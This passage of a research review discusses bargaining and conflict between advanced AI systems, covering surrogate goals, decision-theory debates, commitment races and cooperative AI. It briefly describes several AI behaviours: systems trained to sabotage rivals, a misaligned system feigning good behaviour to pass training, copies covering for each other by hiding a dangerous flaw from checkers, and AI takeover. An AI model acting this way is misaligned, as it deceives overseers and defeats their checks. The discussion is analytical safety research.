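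The paper appeared in April 2026 but uses much older models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and it refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might rewrite threats more reliably, but they might also be quicker to detect, within a single conversation, that a surrogate threat is harmless.

The scenarios were also simpler than most real disputes, because the target could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, David might answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party that the surrogate threat would not.

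The experiment also did not require any threatener to choose which threat to make, yet surrogate goals protect people only if extortionists believe in them and switch targets. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat, which would begin to test this. An outsider might find the three-step method easier to check than a fine-tuned model, since part of it is ordinary code, but would still need to know that the user is running that code.

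## What to study, who should do it, and when

Much of this research may be unnecessary if advanced AI systems can do it better. A reader of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* asked why people shouldn't leave these problems to such systems. Future systems will have strong reasons to avoid ruinous conflicts, and unlike today's researchers, they will know which rivals they face. One might also expect a system that starts with a flawed decision theory to notice how the flaw harms it and rewrite itself.

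### Whether an agent can repair its own decision theory

Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen argued about this in 2018. Cohen was more than 99% confident that things would go well with a superintelligent system that shared human values and followed causal decision theory (CDT). He accepted that it would soon stop following CDT but trusted whatever it chose to become. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that, by CDT's own standard, agents should replace it as soon as possible. They count this against CDT because they expect a correct theory to give agents reason to keep following it.

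The replacement keeps part of the flaw. Suppose a CDT agent rebuilds itself at noon and faces Newcomb's problem that evening. If the predictor will examine the agent in the afternoon, the rebuilding can affect the prediction, so the agent designs its successor to take one box. But if the predictor examined the original agent in the morning, nothing done at noon can change the prediction, so it designs its successor to take both boxes. An accurate predictor would have foreseen this in the morning and left the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky calls this kind of successor "Son-of-CDT".

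He argued that an LDT agent could exploit Son-of-CDT in the Ultimatum Game by refusing any offer below $9.99 of the $10. Suppose the LDT agent adopts this policy after working out how CDT agents design their successors. The CDT agent treats the policy as fixed. A successor that insisted on an even split would get nothing, while one that offered $9.99 would keep a cent, so the CDT agent builds one that offers $9.99. If the CDT agent had been the sort that builds a stubborn successor regardless, the LDT agent would have had no reason to hold out. But the CDT agent ignores this, because building a stubborn successor now can't cause the LDT agent to have chosen a different policy.

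Cohen objected that "Son-of-CDT" could be almost anything, because a CDT agent decides what to build based on the rivals it expects. If the LDT agent treats any kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind. To close this loophole, the LDT agent would have to mistreat every agent created after the first CDT agent existed. People who follow CDT already exist, so this would include every future AI system. Yudkowsky replied that CDT agents would all tend to build the same algorithm, which is as well defined as CDT itself. Another participant pointed out that the LDT agent also has to know its opponent's history, which the opponent might be able to hide.

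If the successor can hide its history, exploiting it becomes a gamble. An LDT agent that can't tell Son-of-CDT from other agents can hold out, getting 9.99 from those that give in and nothing from the rest, or accept an even split and get 5 from everyone. Holding out is better on average only if more than about half of the agents it meets give in.

Cohen's other reply was that the first superintelligent system would prevent anyone from building a rival, so there would be no LDT agent to exploit it. He admitted that relying on this argument would concede a good deal. The argument doesn't apply if several systems reach a similar level at about the same time, which is the situation most research on conflict is about.

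Yudkowsky also gave a practical reason to study LDT even if the first powerful system follows CDT. He thinks designers should understand the theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use. Similarly, he would have more trust in a programmer who chose a simple sorting method if that programmer also understood the complicated one. By studying LDT, designers learn which kinds of thinking a CDT system has to avoid.

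### Beliefs or values

The wider question is whether capable agents will end up with the same decision theory. In a later discussion, one participant argued that decision theories are more like values than like beliefs about the world. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is biased will usually come to agree after enough tosses, but no experiment settles Newcomb's problem. Both sides already agree that one-boxers leave richer, and they disagree about whether this shows that one-boxing is rational. A CDT agent and an EDT agent that each improve themselves by their own standards may therefore end up with different decision theories.

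Another participant found this very implausible. He pointed out that beliefs don't always converge either, since someone who gives an idea zero probability will never accept it, whatever the evidence. He expected decision theories to fall into a few classes, with nearly all real minds in one of them, but he admitted nobody had studied this properly.

Competition might make agents converge on one decision theory even if argument doesn't. If LDT agents reliably gained more resources than CDT agents, developers would copy them and the others would fall behind. DiGiovanni doubts this, because a CDT agent can get most of the same advantages by making commitments. A reader replied that a CDT agent that commits in all these cases has in effect become an LDT agent. In their example, the counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it lands tails. If it lands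 heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, so a CDT agent that could visibly commit to paying would do so.

DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether others see the commitment in time. Competition favours agents whose visible habits lead others to treat them well. It doesn't favour an agent that pays 100 dollars when it learned of the bet only after the coin landed tails and had no earlier chance to commit. It also gives an agent little reason to demand only a fair share if its rivals will commit before they can see its demand. Competition may therefore lead agents to keep useful promises but not to avoid a commitment race.

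Training could even push models toward taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) that, under certain assumptions, some common reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies that do this. The result fits what happened to Kimi when researchers trained it against copies of itself.

The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. A mistaken belief about physics will eventually produce a failed prediction, but a system with an unfortunate attitude to Newcomb's problem may use that same attitude to judge every outcome and so find nothing wrong.

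Designers may not need to settle the philosophical dispute, however, because they choose a system's policy in advance, when the main theories usually agree. The participant who compared decision theories to values suggested that developers could also postpone the question by building systems that avoid acting on any decision theory humans might reject after more thought, and that help humans think it through. This would be difficult in a fast-moving negotiation, where waiting is itself a choice that would be wrong under some theories.

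### When research on conflict adds something to alignment

Even if AI systems don't all reason alike, research aimed specifically at conflict might still be redundant. Most AI safety research is on intent alignment, which means making a system do what its overseers want, and an aligned system would presumably avoid wars that its overseers don't want. In 2022 Clifton, DiGiovanni and Sammy Martin argued that research on conflict makes a difference only if AI systems won't always avoid costly conflict by themselves, and if intent alignment is either not enough to prevent such conflict or not necessary for reducing it.

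Systems might fail to avoid war because they can't make believable commitments or share private information safely. Competition may make it risky to adopt tools for this early on, and some of the computing problems involved may be very hard. Systems might also want conflict for its own sake. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and a war would leave them with 30 each. If each cares only about how far it is ahead of the other, war and an even split are both worth 0 to each agent, while a 60/40 split is worth 20 to one and −20 to the other. No division would make both agents better off than war, so better ways to make commitments or share information would not help.

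If alignment succeeds, a system should check with its overseers before it does anything as drastic as starting a war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe several ways this safeguard could fail:

- Developers may already have locked in a design that can't solve some bargaining problems.
- The system may have gradually distorted what its overseers want, without intending to.
- A catastrophe may have left nobody able to correct the system's misunderstandings.

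If alignment fails, developers probably couldn't teach a system subtle rules about bargaining, but they might still avoid making it spiteful. Suppose overseers train two security systems together and repeatedly keep whichever scores higher. Lowering the other system's score by 2 points then helps a system just as much as raising its own by 2, so the training rewards sabotage. Judging each system separately removes that incentive. Developers can do this without knowing what goals the systems are acquiring. Similarly, an observer of early human evolution might have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm each other without foreseeing what else they would value. Developers have to take this precaution early, before a misaligned system learns to behave well merely to pass its training.

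Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni say the real disagreements are about how likely and how large such conflicts are, and how well specific measures would work. They do not claim to have shown that research on conflict is a better use of resources than research on alignment. Another critic argued that aligning each AI system with its own user would basically solve the problems in a set of stories about how competition between AI systems could lead to disaster.

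### What can wait for better assistants

If alignment succeeds, aligned AI assistants could later do much of the research on conflict far faster than people can now, so Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni advise against spending much time today on questions that can wait. They suggest writing a manual for the people who will oversee these assistants, with instructions for avoiding bad commitments and perhaps for forbidding some lines of thought, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

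Replying to the reader who wanted to leave everything to the AI systems, DiGiovanni agreed that some questions can wait, but fewer than the reader thought. The people who build early systems will make decisions about commitments before those systems can advise them. They might, for instance, train a system to make only fair demands and add no other protection, which DiGiovanni considers a mistake. He also thinks it would be complacent to assume that early systems, however good at other problems, will understand commitment races better than human specialists do.

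Research can also show how cautious to be. If it found that even well-aligned systems would often end up in conflict just by following their incentives, that would be a reason to deploy them more slowly. DiGiovanni proposes, at a minimum, telling aligned systems to be careful with difficult decision theory problems when they might have to act without consulting anyone. But this instruction only helps if the people who write it know which problems are difficult.

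The Center on Long-Term Risk is preparing to hand some of its questions to AI assistants and expects two bottlenecks. Assistants would lack the specialised material and software they need, and nobody can quickly check whether a conceptual argument is right. An assistant could produce a thousand pages on safe Pareto improvements, and a researcher might need months to find the one subtle mistake that makes the work useless. The Center is building a benchmark to learn which tasks it can trust to assistants. In some of the benchmark's tasks, a model has to reproduce the Center's unpublished results or distinguish an important objection from one that only sounds plausible. The Center also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle errors.

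Wei Dai would prefer to put superhuman amounts of computation into philosophy before relying on any particular decision theory. He worries that any theory people settle on now may have a flaw that other agents can exploit, for instance in how quickly or cleverly its followers make commitments. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that people are still very far from knowing what rationality and morality consist of. He thinks the most important thing for now is to build up and preserve "normative option value", which here would mean keeping the ability to adopt a better theory later.

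Yudkowsky had doubted this kind of plan in 2012. He thought it very unreliable to have an AI system answer a philosophical question that its designers couldn't solve themselves. Such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and more computing power doesn't fix that. He compared such a plan to a claim to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will after running for a thousand years on one processor. Dai himself regards bad philosophy by AI systems as a serious risk.

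Dai's plan faces the same obstacle as the Center's, because someone has to recognise good philosophical reasoning before trusting a system to do it. It also needs time, which a commitment race would take away. But his emphasis on keeping options open supports some of the precautions that DiGiovanni and the Center recommend, since a system that has committed itself to a crude demand can't adopt a better theory it discovers later.

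Others think this matters much less than preventing AI systems from seizing power. In the discussion about convergence, one participant called extortion between AI systems an exotic failure compared with a takeover, and expected a self-improving system to protect itself before anyone could extort it. According to another participant, researchers at Yudkowsky's own institute studied decision theory mainly because the strange advice of CDT and EDT suggests that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, and clearing this up might help with AI safety in general. This research has not produced a quick breakthrough so far.

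Even if takeover is much more likely than catastrophic conflict, it might not be the better problem for the next researcher to work on. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of takeover is 10% and another team would reduce it by one part in a thousand, to 9.99%, because many people already work on it. If the chance of catastrophic conflict is 1% and another team would reduce it by one part in a hundred, to 0.99%, each team has a 0.01% chance of preventing a disaster. The choice then depends on which disaster is worse. People most worried about suffering on a very large scale have more reason to choose conflict. The problems also overlap, because copies of a system that reason in a certain way might cover for each other. For example, a copy checking a plan might not report a dangerous flaw because another copy wrote the plan.

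### Who has a reason to do it

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AI developers may be in a good position to prevent bargaining failures, and examines whether they would do so by default. Developers control how their systems are trained and what commitments those systems can make. But they have less incentive to prevent conflict than the total harm would justify. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a clash between two developers' systems that would cost each developer 100 and everyone else a total of 10,000. Removing this risk would be worth 2 to each developer and 200 to everyone else. If the precaution cost 10, the developers wouldn't pay for it, even though it would be worth 204 in total. Independent researchers or governments would have to make the precaution cheap enough for developers, or require it.

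Academic researchers can do some of the general work. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* proposes a research agenda for a game theory of highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied. The agenda focuses on cooperation, but the same mathematics would also be useful to someone who wanted to exploit such agents.

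### Skills that serve both sides

Differential progress means trying to develop protective knowledge before dangerous knowledge. The usual example is that far fewer people would have died on the roads if seat belts had come before fast cars. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Clifton and Martin argued that the Foundation should favour skills that reliably make people better off over those that are dangerously useful for harm as well as good.

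General strategic skill is especially hard to restrict to good uses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of learning to communicate honestly with someone whose interests differ from one's own. An agent has to learn to make its messages believable and to detect lies, and both abilities would make it a better deceiver. The paper adds that competition between groups has plausibly driven the greatest advances in cooperation, in both biology and human culture. If developers train AI systems by having teams compete, the systems may learn to coerce outsiders as well as to cooperate with teammates.

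The essay *Cooperative AI* accepts that these skills are also needed for deception and extortion, but argues that developers are creating them anyway. On this view, the field's main task is to study the skills as they appear and find ways to encourage their beneficial uses. This is a fair defence of research on abilities that any capable model will acquire, such as guessing what another party wants, but a weaker defence of specialised discoveries that nobody else was likely to make soon.

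The power to make commitments has a similar problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats commitment as neither good nor bad in itself. AI assistants might find workable deals on trade or carbon emissions by searching through far more possible agreements than human negotiators can. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that even a promise to behave well can help an extortionist. Its example is a hacker who locks a victim's files and demands a ransom. If the files are worth $10,000 to the victim, who thinks there is only a 50% chance of getting them back after paying, the victim will pay up to $5,000. If the hacker can make a binding promise to restore the files, the victim will pay up to $10,000. The promise benefits both of them once the files are locked, but it also makes locking other people's files more profitable.

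A poorly designed commitment can also hurt whoever makes it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp at a fixed price some have blamed for its bankruptcy. An AI system that committed to cooperating in all circumstances would likewise attract others who would exploit it.

General verification tools can also prove that a threat is real, so researchers could do some good just by choosing which facts to make provable. A tool that shows only that a system has a surrogate goal, or that it will stop short of an attack, would be less useful to an extortionist.

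Defences against threats look safer because they mainly help victims, but they can also get in the way of cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that cooperation often relies on coercion. For example, a builder who could gain 100 by abandoning a job becomes trustworthy by signing a contract with a penalty of 150. A builder known to resist every threat, including that penalty, could not reassure the customer this way. A good defence has to resist extortion while still allowing an agent to accept penalties in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a teaching unit for newcomers to the field, makes a similar point about social norms, which don't work if nobody can punish those who break them.

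SPIs have the most evenly shared benefits of these, but they can still harm people outside the bargain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems, which help criminals cooperate at everyone else's expense. If two gangs replaced their shootings with simulated ones, some bystanders would be spared, but more gang members would survive to rob people. For a war that could kill millions, the benefit to bystanders would almost certainly outweigh this harm.

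Nobody has a reliable way to measure any of this. Clifton and Martin could offer only early work on how to define and measure cooperative intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research into how far the beneficial skills can be developed ahead of the harmful ones. Its teaching unit notes that people might not have seen the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. Researchers studying catastrophic conflict between AI systems have even less to go on, since they want to find safeguards before any such conflict has occurred.

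### What to publish

Researchers can't take back a result once they publish it, so the Cooperative AI Foundation advises them to err on the side of caution and to consult safety-minded colleagues before pursuing or publishing anything risky. This advice is sensible for a method of attack but less clearly so for a warning, because withholding a warning can also do irreversible harm.

By default, the Center on Long-Term Risk will keep its benchmark of research skills private rather than give it to AI companies as a training target. It worries that the benchmark could help companies improve their models' conceptual reasoning in general, which would be useful for much more than SPIs. However, it is considering showing the companies' safety teams examples of models making hasty commitments, and it plans to write a plain explanation of SPIs for their technical staff, neither of which would give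 the companies a ready-made way to train stronger reasoners.

Withholding the benchmark may leave the systems that actually bargain worse at reasoning about SPIs than they could have been, if the benchmark would have made models better at it. The Center has not published an estimate of this loss or of the danger from sharing the benchmark, and both would be hard to estimate. A single benchmark on a narrow subject would probably add little to the general abilities of models already trained on enormous amounts of material, so the danger may be small. But the Center can still release the benchmark later.

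Leaving designers ignorant of game theory and decision theory is riskier than leaving them without a benchmark. A developer who has never heard of surrogate goals could forbid them by accident, and one who has never heard of commitment races could build a system that enters one. Yudkowsky and Soares joke about hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones, who might adopt the "correct" theory and end up worse off. They mean it as an argument against theories whose followers can expect to suffer from learning more. It also gives designers a reason to study several theories, because someone who knows only one can't see where it goes wrong.

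Publishing research also makes it available for AI models to learn from. The Center suggests that companies could include good material on SPIs in their training data. A model would see unpublished research only if someone put it in a prompt, which might never happen for a system bargaining under pressure. If researchers keep careful work private, models will still learn about threats and commitments from other sources, including cruder arguments for committing first.

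How widely a defence spreads can matter more than whether it is secret. When Alice threatened 100 people at once, teaching a few of them to refuse increased the destruction, but teaching enough of them ended it. Researchers who find such a defence should therefore either publish it widely or withhold it, rather than share it with a select few.

Rival governments face the same choice about whether to share AI safety research with each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risks and benefits depend on the area of research, and one of its tests is how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities. A technique for predicting how an opponent will respond to threats would do badly on that test, while a method for proving that one's own system has made no blind commitment would do better. The method would also be almost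 worthless if kept secret, because a rival who can't use it won't believe the proof.
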